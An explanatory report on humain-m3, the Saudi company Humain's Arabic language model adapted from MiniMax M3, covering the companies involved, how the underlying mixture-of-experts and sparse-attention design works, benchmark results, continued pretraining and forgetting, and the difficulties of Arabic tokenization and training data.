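# humain-m3: the Saudi Arabic language model built on China's MiniMax M3

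## What did Humain announce, and who built the model?

humain-m3 is a large language model for Arabic, the kind of AI system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Saudi company Humain announced it on 3 September 2026 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. In the announcement, which GDN Online carried almost whole, Humain described the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". MiniMax is a Chinese AI developer, and humain-m3 is a version of its model MiniMax M3 with a large amount of extra training on Arabic text.

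Humain opened a research preview of humain-m3 that day. Researchers and developers could send text to the model through Humain Node, the company's online platform for using AI models, and report back on how it performed. They could not yet download it, but Humain planned to allow that the following month, after safety training.

Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, said the company took on the project because hundreds of millions of people speak Arabic, yet the most advanced AI systems serve it poorly. Humain also reported that humain-m3 had the highest average score among the leading models it compared on seven public Arabic tests.

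### The two companies

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), set up Humain in May 2025, in the week of a visit by US President Donald Trump. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company, according to PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), and is also prime minister and chairman of PIF. PIF gave Humain the job of building data centres, buying hardware, selling cloud computing, developing models and turning them into products, and consolidating the country's scattered data centre projects.

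Sixteen months later, the company had grown in most of those directions. Asharq Bloomberg's *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists partnerships with the American companies Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Qualcomm, AMD, Cisco, Microsoft, Adobe and xAI. By then Humain's products included a chatbot, a line of computers and a software product for businesses, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, though without a date or size for the offering. Language models are one part of the business. Its much larger ambition is to have 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030.

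Reports from September describe Humain as PIF-owned, but PIF now holds only 51%. The oil company Saudi Aramco completed its purchase of the other 49% at the start of November, under an agreement that Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) traces back to October 2025. Aramco is investing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026. It will also contribute AI, computing and digital assets, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). PIF still controls Humain, and the Saudi state is also Aramco's main owner.

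MiniMax, by contrast, is a young commercial company that is losing money. Yan Junjie, its chief executive, founded it in Shanghai in 2022. Besides language models it makes Hailuo AI, which AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026) calls its flagship video generator. It listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 9 January 2026. RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026) records an offer price of HK$165, a first-day close of HK$345 and HK$4.8 billion (about $619 million) raised. Its backers already included a Gulf investor, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, as well as the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *MiniMax jumps 91% in Hong Kong debut after $619m IPO* (2026). By June MiniMax was preparing a second listing, on the Chinese mainland, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

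MiniMax's half-year accounts show why a foreign commission would appeal to it. 卜 (2026) reports in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* that the company had revenue of $117 million in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the figure a year earlier, and a loss of $358 million. Research and development alone cost $297 million. Customers outside mainland China brought in 60.8% of revenue. Sales to developers and businesses rose from less than a third of revenue a year earlier to 63.4%, more than MiniMax's own consumer apps brought in.

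Dou reported in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* that MiniMax shares rose by as much as 11.3% on the morning after Humain's announcement and closed up 1.8%.

### The vocabulary of the announcement

Humain describes humain-m3 as a mixture-of-experts model with 428 billion parameters. It says the model was further pretrained on more than one trillion tokens of Arabic.

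A **token** is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes as one unit. A short, common word is usually a single token, while a long or rare one breaks into several. One written Arabic word can express what takes several words in English. For example, *wasayaktubūnahā* means "and they will write it", and a model may well need several tokens for it. To write, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If a long book comes to 200,000 tokens, a trillion tokens is five million long books.

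**Parameters**, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine what it does. They are commonly stored at two bytes each, so 428 billion of them fill about 856 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. In a mixture of experts, each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so the model uses only about 23 billion of its parameters for each token.

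**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a huge body of text and, at each point, has to predict the next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Over a text of *T* tokens, training tries to make the average penalty as small as possible:

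L = −(1/T) Σ log p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

After each batch of text, the training software shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered L. The model learns grammar and facts from this process alone, to the extent that they help with prediction, so the mix of languages in the text matters a great deal. Humain's phrase "further pre-trained" refers to continued pretraining, which applies the same procedure to new text, starting from a finished model instead of from random numbers.

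After pretraining, a model can continue a text well but still answers questions poorly. **Post-training** then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse harmful requests. This stage uses far less text than pretraining, and much of that text is written or rated for the purpose. Humain (2025) described both stages for an earlier Arabic model, which was trained on a very large Arabic dataset and then refined with the help of more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators. Safety training is part of post-training. Humain held back the release of humain-m3 for safety training, so people who tried the preview in September were using a model whose safety training was unfinished.

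MiniMax M3 has **open weights**, which means anyone can download its parameters under whatever licence the developer sets. When humain-m3 was announced, it did not have open weights. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run an open-weights model on their own machines, keep their data there and train the model further, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. News reports often call such models "open source", but the term is imprecise because the download may not include the training data or the code that produced the model.

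### Who did the Arabic training?

M3's weights are open, so Humain could in principle have done the Arabic training itself, but accounts differ on whether it did.

Humain (2026) credits MiniMax in the headline of its press release, which includes the words "Developed by MiniMax". Xinhua, China's state news agency, also reported that Humain had commissioned a Chinese company to develop the model, according to 财闻's *MiniMax M3模型打造！沙特人工智能公司推出中企开发的阿拉伯语大模型* (2026). But 王 (2026), writing for the official account of Xuhui, MiniMax's home district in Shanghai, reported in *大模型出海有新模式！沙特基于MiniMax底座，打造本土阿拉伯语大模型* that MiniMax provided its open model and Humain's team adapted it.

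Humain's version deserves more weight. It comes from the customer, and a company that had spent a year promoting home-grown Saudi AI had little to gain from crediting a foreign contractor with its own engineers' work. 王's article argues that Chinese firms have moved from selling finished apps to exporting base models for other countries to build on, and that argument is stronger if the Saudis built Humain's model. Xinhua's report is not independent confirmation, because it relies on Humain's statement. The word "delivered" identifies who handed over the finished model, but not who collected the Arabic text, who chose what went into it or whose computers were used for training. Humain may have played a large part in any of these.

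Press reports also misdescribed the kind of training. 刘 (2026), in *沙特基于MiniMax M3推出阿拉伯语大模型*, wrote that the trillion Arabic tokens went into post-training, and 硅星人Pro's *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户* (2026) held that post-training alone had produced the new model. Humain called it further pretraining, which fits the quantity, since a trillion tokens is normal for pretraining but implausible for post-training. Middle East AI News (2026) made the opposite mistake by leaving out "further" and saying the model was pre-trained on a trillion tokens of Arabic, which implies that its training began there. humain-m3 was built from M3, which had already been trained on other text.

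### From Humain's founding to humain-m3

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May 2025 | The Crown Prince announces the launch of Humain |
| 25 August 2025 | Humain launches Humain Chat, an Arabic chatbot that runs on its own model, ALLaM 34B |
| 9 January 2026 | MiniMax lists in Hong Kong |
| 1 June 2026 | MiniMax launches M3 |
| June 2026 | MiniMax publishes M3's weights |
| 3 September 2026 | Humain announces humain-m3 and opens the research preview |

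M3's launch date comes from MiniMax's release notes, which SemiAnalysis cites. MiniMax created the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the day after the launch. The three months between the launch and humain-m3 are a poor measure of how long the work took, because MiniMax had M3 before anyone else and, if it did the Arabic training, could have started before June. 硅星人Pro emphasized the gap as a sign of how quickly a country can get its own model by starting from someone else's.

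### Not the first Arabic model

Humain-m3 was not the first Arabic model from Humain, from Saudi Arabia or in the world, as the second row of the table shows. Humain's own publications are enough to establish this, but claims that it was the first spread widely in September. Dou wrote that Humain had released the world's first large language model designed specifically for Arabic, 刘 called it Humain's first Arabic model, and 王 called it Saudi Arabia's first.

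Humain Chat, which the company launched more than a year before humain-m3, runs on ALLaM 34B, a 34-billion-parameter model that Humain described as "Arabic-first by design". It built on earlier models from the National Center for AI, part of the government's Saudi Data and AI Authority. Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier* (2025) put ALLaM's training data at more than 500 billion Arabic tokens. In the humain-m3 announcement, Humain mentioned the ALLaM family as an example of the models it develops itself. 硅星人Pro reported this correctly and noted that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar also had their own Arabic models.

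The main change for Humain is that humain-m3's basic design and most of its general abilities come from another company's model, MiniMax M3. Amin presented Humain Chat in 2025 as the work of "Saudi talent", and the company said its team had built ALLaM 34B from the ground up. humain-m3 has more than twelve times as many parameters as ALLaM 34B and, on the published figures, was trained on about twice as much Arabic text.

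## How does the MiniMax M3 model underneath work?

MiniMax M3 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 6,144 numbers, and passes that vector through 60 layers. In each layer, an attention step first mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings". A feed-forward step then processes each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into the probability that each of the 200,064 tokens in its vocabulary comes next.

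These dimensions come from M3's public configuration file, which the research firm SemiAnalysis summarises in its profile of the model. M3 uses less computation than a standard transformer in both steps, through mixture of experts in the feed-forward step and MiniMax Sparse Attention when attending to long texts.

### Mixture of experts

In a standard ("dense") transformer, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network of every layer. M3 works this way only in its first three layers. Each of the other 57 has 128 smaller networks, the experts, and a router that chooses among them. For each token, the layer does the following:

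1. The router calculates a score between 0 and 1 for every expert from the token's vector.
2. It picks four experts by score, after adding a small correction to each. Developers commonly use such corrections to stop a few experts from receiving most of the tokens.
3. The four experts process the vector, and so does one shared expert that handles every token.
4. The layer adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

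If *x* is the token's vector and *E* an expert's output, the result is:

y = E_shared(x) + 2 Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

The sum runs over the four chosen experts, *gᵢ* is the weight of expert *i*, and the 2 is a fixed scaling factor. If the four scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the usual practice of dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10.

For every token in every layer, the router makes a new selection of four experts out of 128, which gives about 10.7 million possible combinations each time. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns an expert to medicine or to Arabic. The router and the experts are trained together, and this training determines which tokens each expert processes. The resulting division is often hard to describe.

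Based on the sizes in its configuration file, M3 uses about 23 billion of its 428 billion parameters, or 5.4%, for each token. One expert has about 56.6 million parameters, so 128 experts in each of 57 layers have about 413 billion, nearly the whole model. A token uses only five experts per layer, which have about 16 billion parameters across the 57 layers. The other 7 billion or so are in attention and other parts that every token uses. Nvidia's model card for M3 lists 22 billion parameters per token, probably because of a difference in rounding or counting.

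For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter it uses. M3 therefore needs about 46 billion operations per token, compared with 856 billion for a dense model of the same size. Whoever runs M3 still has to keep all 428 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

### Why ordinary attention gets expensive

For every token, an attention layer calculates three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the key of each token so far, and a high result marks that token as relevant. The layer turns these results into weights that add up to one, then takes the weighted average of the values:

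weight(t, i) = exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d) / Σ exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d)

output(t) = Σ weight(t, i) vᵢ

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and both sums run over all tokens up to and including *t*. In "The editor returned the manuscript because it was too long", a well-trained model gives "manuscript" a high weight when processing "it", which adds information about the manuscript to the vector for "it".

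M3 runs 64 such calculations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. They form four groups of 16, and the heads in a group share their keys and values. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, saves memory but does not reduce the number of comparisons.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. The thousandth token needs a thousand comparisons, including one with itself, and a text of *N* tokens needs N(N + 1)/2 in total. That is about 500,000 comparisons per head for 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million tokens, so a text a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many. M3's context window, the most text it can handle at once, is 1,048,576 tokens, or about five long books. MiniMax guarantees at least half of that on its own service.

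### How MiniMax Sparse Attention selects text

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how MiniMax reduces the computation that full attention requires. A quick first pass finds the passages that are likely to matter, and full attention then covers only those. M3 uses the method in all but its first three layers.

The method divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. In the first pass, called the index branch, each of the four groups of heads has one extra query, which the layer compares with a single extra key for every token so far. A block's score is the highest score of any token in it, so one highly relevant token is enough to bring in those around it. Each group keeps 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token. The main branch then runs ordinary attention over those blocks, which hold at most 16 × 128 = 2,048 tokens.

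Suppose a user fills M3's whole context window with contracts and then asks about a clause near the beginning. For the last token of the question, the index branch scores all 1,048,576 tokens, which are divided into 8,192 blocks, and each group keeps 16 blocks, or 0.2% of the text. The main branch works with the exact wording of the blocks kept, so a group that leaves out the block with the clause gets nothing from the clause in that layer. The other three groups choose separately, and the next layer makes a new selection.

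Lai and colleagues also give a formula for the cost. With M3's dimensions, the average number of operations per token in one layer is:

ordinary attention: 2 × 64 × 128 × N

MiniMax Sparse Attention: 4 × 128 × N + 4 × 64 × 128 × 2,048

In the second line, the first term is the index branch and the second is the main branch. The results for four lengths of text are:

| Length of text (tokens) | Ordinary attention (million operations) | MiniMax Sparse Attention (million operations) | Reduction |
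|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 67 | 69 | none |
| 32,768 | 537 | 84 | 6.4 times |
| 131,072 | 2,147 | 134 | 16 times |
| 1,048,576 | 17,180 | 604 | 28.4 times |

The last row matches the 28.4-fold reduction that Lai and colleagues report. The method helps only with long documents, large collections of code or long sessions of automated work, not with short questions to a chatbot.

The reduction in computation is also limited. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, points out that the index branch still has to scan every earlier token, so it needs more computation as the text gets longer. At the full window it already accounts for 89% of the operations, and by the formula the reduction can never exceed 32 times. The first three of M3's 60 layers use ordinary attention, so the reduction across the whole model is smaller than in a single sparse-attention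 layer, at about 12 times by the same formula.

The index branch needs its own penalty during training. Choosing 16 blocks is a yes-or-no decision, so the usual penalty for bad predictions doesn't show how to adjust the index scores. Lai and colleagues add a second penalty for the gap between the index scores and the weights that the main branch calculates. This penalty changes only the index branch. When they let it change the rest of the model too, test scores gradually fell, which they attribute to the model simplifying its own attention to make it easier to match. They also run full attention at the start of training, because an untrained index branch would pick blocks almost at random.

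### Measured speed and quality

MiniMax has published two sets of speed-ups at one million tokens, with different baselines. Lai and colleagues compared a model using MiniMax Sparse Attention with the same model using ordinary grouped-query attention, on Nvidia H800 chips. Sparse attention made the model 14.2 times faster at processing the prompt and 7.6 times faster at writing the answer. They tested a model with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, not M3 itself. Both speed-ups fall short of the theoretical 28.4 times because selecting blocks and gathering them from memory also takes time.

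For M3 itself, MiniMax's launch post reports that the model processes the prompt more than 9 times as fast as the company's previous generation and generates the answer more than 15 times as fast, with one-twentieth of the computation per token. MiniMax's model card identifies the previous generation as M2. The figures compare two whole models, so they may include the effect of other changes between them.

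Skipping more than 99% of a long text could easily make a model worse, so Lai and colleagues tested this by training three versions of the 109-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens each. One used ordinary attention, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from ordinary to sparse attention late in training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they scored 67.0, 67.2 and 66.8, respectively. Differences on other tests were larger, but some favored ordinary attention and others favored sparse attention. On the programming test HumanEval, for example, the version with sparse attention almost from the start scored 64.0, compared with 61.0 for ordinary attention and 57.9 for the late switch.

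The long-text results were also close. After further training on long texts, the late-switch version scored 72.1 on RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long inputs, and the ordinary version scored 72.0. On HELMET's tasks of retrieving and ranking documents, the late-switch version scored 32.5 against the ordinary version's 34.6, and Lai and colleagues list long-text retrieval as a remaining weakness. Both tests used texts of about 128,000 tokens, an eighth of M3's window. The evidence for equal quality is therefore much stronger at that length than at a million tokens, where the paper reports the largest speed-ups.

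### Images, video and thinking modes

M3 accepts text, images and video, and answers in text. A separate 32-layer network, the vision encoder, cuts a picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and converts them into vectors the same size as M3's text vectors. It merges neighbouring squares in groups of four, so a picture of 2,016 by 2,016 pixels takes up about 5,200 tokens in the context window. For video, it also merges pairs of frames. Nvidia's model card lists a maximum video length of 30 minutes.

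MiniMax says it trained M3 on text, images and video together from the first step, whereas many developers attach a vision encoder to a language model already trained on text. It believes this connects them more deeply. The company particularly emphasizes documents in which text and pictures alternate, as on a web page. It rebuilt how it prepares such data and says it can now scale training to around 100 trillion tokens. That figure is not necessarily the amount used for M3, which Nvidia's model card lists as undisclosed, along with the data's origin. Outsiders therefore do not know how much Arabic M3 was trained on before the extra trillion tokens.

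M3 can also write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. This "thinking" often helps with mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks, but the extra tokens take time and cost money. At launch, users could turn thinking on or off. The model card now lists three settings: enabled, disabled and adaptive, in which M3 determines whether a request needs it.

### Coding and agent results at launch

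MiniMax built M3 mainly for programming and for work as an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. These are some of the scores that it published in June 2026, as SemiAnalysis lists them:

| Test | Task | M3's score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real, human-checked software bugs | 80.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix harder bugs in professional code | 59.0% |
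| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete tasks on a command line | 66.0% |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 83.5% |
| MCP Atlas | Combine several software tools | 74.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | 75.2% |

MiniMax reported that M3 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro, and slightly lower than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This put M3, an open-weight model, near the best commercial models of the time. On PostTrainBench, which gives an agent 12 hours to train small models without help, M3 scored 37, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5 and 42 for Opus 4.7.

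MiniMax tested M3 itself, mostly on its own computers, and for many of the tests it used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to connect the model to its tools. Such choices affect the scores. At least one score is also inconsistent, since the notes to the launch post give 70.06% for OSWorld-Verified, about five points below the figure in the table. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave M3 a score of 59.1 on its Agentic Index, according to the catalogue LabIndex.

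The launch post also describes a longer trial, in which M3 had to speed up a piece of code for Nvidia chips. The model worked for about 24 hours without human help, submitted 147 versions and made the code 9.4 times faster. Its best version was the 145th, whereas most other models stopped improving within 30 attempts. This is a single example that MiniMax chose, but it shows the kind of work the company wanted a long context window for.

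### M3's position in December 2026

MiniMax launched its newest language model, M3.1 Flash, on 19 October 2026 and released the weights four days later. It has the same total and active parameter counts and context window as M3, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). MiniMax says it runs nearly three times as fast as M3 and costs users 70% less. Part of the gain comes from a sparser form of attention, according to 财经网's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线，性能全面加强，速度提升3倍，价格降低70%* (2026), a company publicity text.

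It is harder to tell how much more capable M3.1 Flash is, because MiniMax mostly reported its results on newer tests. It scored 73.7% on the programming test DeepSWE v1.1 and 61.7 on OSWorld V2, but neither score is comparable with the June figures. On BankerToolBench, a set of banking tasks that MiniMax reported for both models, the score rose from 76.1 to 76.2.

Against competitors, M3.1 Flash did best at automating office work across several programs. It scored 62.2 on Automation-Bench, while a new model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, scored 60.5, according to 智东西's *正面硬刚DeepSeek！MiniMax M3.1 Flash发布，输出卷到200+TPS，价格砍到1/2* (2026). *Le nouveau modèle IA M3.1 Flash de la société chinoise MiniMax* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 50.3 on the same test. The same article describes M3.1 Flash's coding results as more mixed and reports a high rate of hallucination, the invention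 of false information.

MiniMax no longer has the leading open-weight model. On 3 December the leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses Artificial Analysis's scores. M3 is a capable model from the middle of the year, but MiniMax itself and at least one Chinese rival have overtaken it. Humain cannot simply move its Arabic training to M3.1 Flash, because that training changed M3's parameters, so it would probably have to repeat much of the work.

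### What humain-m3 keeps

humain-m3 has M3's size and its mixture-of-experts design. In the announcement that GDN Online carried, Humain also credits it with strong Arabic understanding and reasoning. LLM Reference's *HUMAIN M3*, a catalogue entry for the preview, adds image and video input, the use of tools as an agent and controllable reasoning modes. 王 goes further and writes that the Arabic training strengthened the model's agent and tool-use abilities, but cites only the seven Arabic tests, none of which measures them.

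No published test shows how well humain-m3 retained M3's other abilities. The extra trillion tokens of training changed the same parameters that M3 uses to write code, interpret images and operate a computer, and such training can weaken old skills while adding new ones. Running humain-m3 on SWE-Bench Pro or OSWorld-Verified under the conditions MiniMax used for M3 would measure the difference. Until someone does, M3's scores are evidence of the abilities humain-m3 started with, and a customer who wants an Arabic-speaking programming agent would have to test it first.

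## How is a general model turned into an Arabic one?

Developers usually turn a general model into an Arabic one through continued pretraining. The training software calculates the same penalty L as in ordinary pretraining, the average of −log p over all tokens, but on Arabic text and starting from a finished model's parameters. If θ stands for all of the parameters, a single shift looks like this in its simplest form:

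θ_new = θ_old − η × (slope of L at θ_old)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each shift in the model's weights. M3 could write code and reason through problems before the Arabic training, and some of that ability carries over between languages.

Test scores for Jais, a series of Arabic models from Abu Dhabi, give a rough idea of how much it helps to start from an existing model. Its developers trained some versions from scratch and adapted others from an English model. Humain's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*, the model page for an older Saudi model, lists scores for both kinds. At 13 billion parameters, the adapted version averaged 51.9 on Arabic tests and 47.7 on English ones, compared with 49.1 and 42.6 for the version trained from scratch. At about 7 billion, the adapted version scored slightly lower in Arabic (45.2 against 46.3) but much higher in English (44.9 against 38.3). The versions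 also differ in their training data, so the starting point may not explain all of the difference.

### Forgetting and its remedies

The main danger is that the model loses earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If all of the new text is Arabic, L measures only how well the model predicts Arabic and doesn't penalise it for getting worse at English or programming.

*MEUSLI* (2026) reports an extreme case of forgetting in a speech recognition system for 28 languages. After further training on Ukrainian alone, the system's word error rate rose from 4.09% to 90.34% in Spanish and from 8.68% to 100.6% in Polish. The rate can exceed 100% because invented words also count as errors. The system had started to write Ukrainian words for speech in other languages. When the developers repeated the training with just 1,000 samples from each original language mixed in, the Spanish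 error rate was 4.82%, and the system still learned Ukrainian, with an error rate of 17.56%. This shows that a small amount of old data can prevent severe forgetting, but the damage occurred in a network that connects sound to a language model, so the percentages are a poor forecast for a 428-billion-parameter text model.

Mixing in old data is known as replay. If *r* is the share of old text in the mix, training minimises:

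L_mix = (1 − r) × L_Arabic + r × L_old

A shift that improves Arabic but badly damages English now raises the second term. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a study of when to introduce specialised text, calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. It also cites a 2026 experiment by Kotha and Liang in which replay helped the model learn the new material, making the new data up to 2.06 times as efficient. The benefit was larger when the original training had included less of the new material. If that holds for languages, replaying old text would be especially useful for a model that had seen little Arabic.

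Replay protects some abilities better than others. *Alif* (2025) adapted Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to Urdu, which uses a form of the Arabic script, and included English text in the training as replay. The adapted model did better than the original on three English tests of reasoning and common sense, but slightly worse on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, where it lost most in science, technology and the humanities. An average can hide such losses. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* describes work in which overall accuracy stayed stable while the model forgot a lot on individual examples.

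The learning rate is the other main control. Developers normally lower it towards the end of pretraining, so that the last batches of text change the model only slightly. A team that wants the model to learn a lot of Arabic has to raise the rate again, which researchers call re-warming. Too high a rate overwrites old abilities, while too low a rate makes the model learn Arabic slowly. The usual compromise is to raise the rate moderately and then gradually lower it again.

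Qatar's Fanar project combined several of these methods. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team adapted Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, with about 120 billion tokens. They prepared three mixes of text for annealing, a final phase of training in which the learning rate falls while the model sees selected data. They also merged models, which in its basic form means averaging the parameters of separately trained versions. The resulting model scored 74.7 on ArabicMMLU, a test with school and professional questions, and 78.9 on the English MMLU, both more than seven points above the project's previous model. The earlier model had only 9 billion parameters and was built on an older version of Gemma, so the larger and newer starting point probably accounts for part of the gain.

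Nobody has published the share of old text or the learning rate used for humain-m3. Humain's reported gain of about nine points over M3 covers only Arabic tests, so how much the model forgot is unknown. M3's design might limit any forgetting somewhat. A token directly changes only the experts that process it, so experts that Arabic text rarely uses should change less. This doesn't apply to the attention layers or the shared expert, because every token uses them.

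### ALLaM's recipe

Unlike humain-m3, ALLaM 7B was trained from scratch by Saudi Arabia's National Center for AI, which published the amounts of data it used. The center began with 4 trillion tokens of English and continued with 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed Arabic and English. The English in the second stage works as replay, which means training on more of the earlier kind of data so that the model keeps what it learned. According to Humain's model page, this recipe preserved the model's English "without catastrophic forgetting".

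The page has no scores from before the Arabic stage, so readers cannot check this directly. ALLaM 7B's English is weak for its size. It averaged 46.9 on 14 English measures, compared with 56.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, and scored 16.1 on the trivia test TriviaQA, where Llama scored 70.1. In Arabic, ALLaM led Llama by 64.4 to 54.1. The English gap could come from forgetting, or from an English stage that was weaker than Meta's.

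ALLaM's developers also had an advantage over anyone who adapts another company's model, because they had the original English training data and could replay it. M3's training data is not public, so an outside team could only approximate it with English, Chinese and code from other sources. MiniMax could use the original data. It could also have started from a version of M3 saved before post-training, if it kept one. Humain's phrase "built on the MiniMax-M3 lineage" is loose enough to cover that.

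### Why Arabic is difficult

Most Arabic words combine a root, usually three consonants, with a pattern of vowels and extra letters. The root k-t-b has to do with writing, and different patterns turn it into *kitāb* (book), *kātib* (writer), *maktab* (office) and *maktūb* (written). English mostly adds pieces to the front or back of a word, while Arabic also changes the inside, so related words may share no more than one or two consecutive letters. Prefixes and suffixes for "and", "the", "to" or "their" create still more forms. Each form therefore appears less often in training text than an English word would, so a model has fewer examples to learn from.

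Ordinary Arabic writing also leaves out the short vowels, so *kataba* (he wrote), *kutiba* (it was written) and *kutub* (books) are all written with the same three letters, k-t-b. The text therefore contains less information about pronunciation and grammar than fully vowelled text would. Readers work out the word from context, and a model has to do the same.

Good Arabic text is also scarce. Abbas and colleagues put Arabic at about 0.5% of web content, against roughly 46% for English, although more than 400 million people speak Arabic. The shortage is worst in science and technology. Much of the informal text is in dialects, which have no standard spelling and can differ so much that speakers of one struggle to understand another. Developers who filter strictly for quality therefore run out of Arabic text long before they run out of English.

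### How tokenizers handle Arabic

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can create a further problem for Arabic. Most developers build it with byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. If the text used to build the tokenizer is mostly English, common English words become single tokens while Arabic words stay in pieces. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) gives the example of *marḥaban* (hello), which one tokenizer split into five tokens, one per letter, while the English word took only one.

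Newer tokenizers need far fewer tokens for Arabic text. Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026), in *Morphemes Without Borders*, measured the average number of tokens per Arabic word for seven tokenizers. OpenAI's GPT-4 needed more than three. The other six, including those of its successor GPT-4o and of ALLaM, needed between about one and two. M3's vocabulary of 200,064 tokens is large enough to cover Arabic well, but whether it does depends on how many of those tokens are Arabic. The tokenizer is public, so anyone could measure this in minutes.

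To see what the difference costs, take an English report of 10,000 words. *The African Language Tax* (2026) measured 1.22 tokens per English word with a current OpenAI tokenizer, which makes 12,200 tokens. Suppose that the Arabic translation has 8,000 words, because Arabic often attaches what English writes separately. The cost then depends on the tokenizer:

| Tokens per Arabic word | Tokens for the translation | Compared with English | Arabic words that fit in M3's context window | Arabic words in a trillion tokens |
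|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 10,400 | 15% fewer | 807,000 | 769 billion |
| 2 | 16,000 | 31% more | 524,000 | 500 billion |
| 3 | 24,000 | 97% more | 350,000 | 333 billion |

In the last row, an Arabic speaker pays almost twice as much as an English speaker for the same report at per-token prices, and the model takes about twice as long to write its answers. With a good tokenizer, this disadvantage disappears, and Arabic can be slightly cheaper.

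The effect on quality is less clear. Alakeel and colleagues gave models a root and a pattern and asked for the resulting word, using real roots and 20 invented ones. GPT-4 had the second-highest score overall, even though its tokenizer broke Arabic into the most pieces. ALLaM and Fanar, both designed for Arabic, failed to apply the patterns to invented roots, which suggests that they had memorised words more than rules. The versions of ALLaM and Fanar tested have 7 and 9 billion parameters, and GPT-4 is probably far larger, so size may explain much of the difference. The result is unfavourable to ALLaM even though Alakeel works at the Saudi authority that created it.

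*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by testing a small Llama model with Arabic tokenizers of different vocabulary sizes. Larger vocabularies needed fewer tokens per word but did not consistently improve accuracy on Arabic tests. The first Fanar model used a tokenizer that takes account of word structure, which *Fanar* (2025) introduced to address the limits of byte pair encoding. But Alakeel and colleagues found that only 17% of the tokenizer's cuts inside words fell on a real boundary between meaningful parts.

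Changing a finished model's tokenizer is possible but awkward, because each new token needs its own vector and the model needs further training to use it. The essay-grading researchers did this with Llama by adding Arabic tokens to its existing vocabulary. Humain has not said whether humain-m3 kept M3's tokenizer or extended it.

### What is in the trillion tokens?

In September, Humain described the Arabic training data only as "more than one trillion tokens of Arabic-native content". "Native" most likely means text that people originally wrote in Arabic, not translations. Abbas and colleagues use the word that way when they contrast native Arabic reasoning examples with the translated ones in their earlier model. But Humain did not define the term, which could also cover text that another AI system generated directly in Arabic.

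Books are among the best sources of careful, long-form Arabic, but even a very large collection falls far short of a trillion tokens. Humain puts the data behind ALLaM 34B at more than 500 billion Arabic tokens and 380 billion words, and lists more than 394,000 Arabic books. At an assumed 80,000 words each, those books would contain about 32 billion words, less than a tenth of the total. The rest of a trillion tokens has to come from sources such as websites, news archives, transcripts, translations or synthetic text. Developers can also use the same text several times. The first Fanar model trained on roughly a trillion tokens in multiple passes, and only 40% of them were Arabic.

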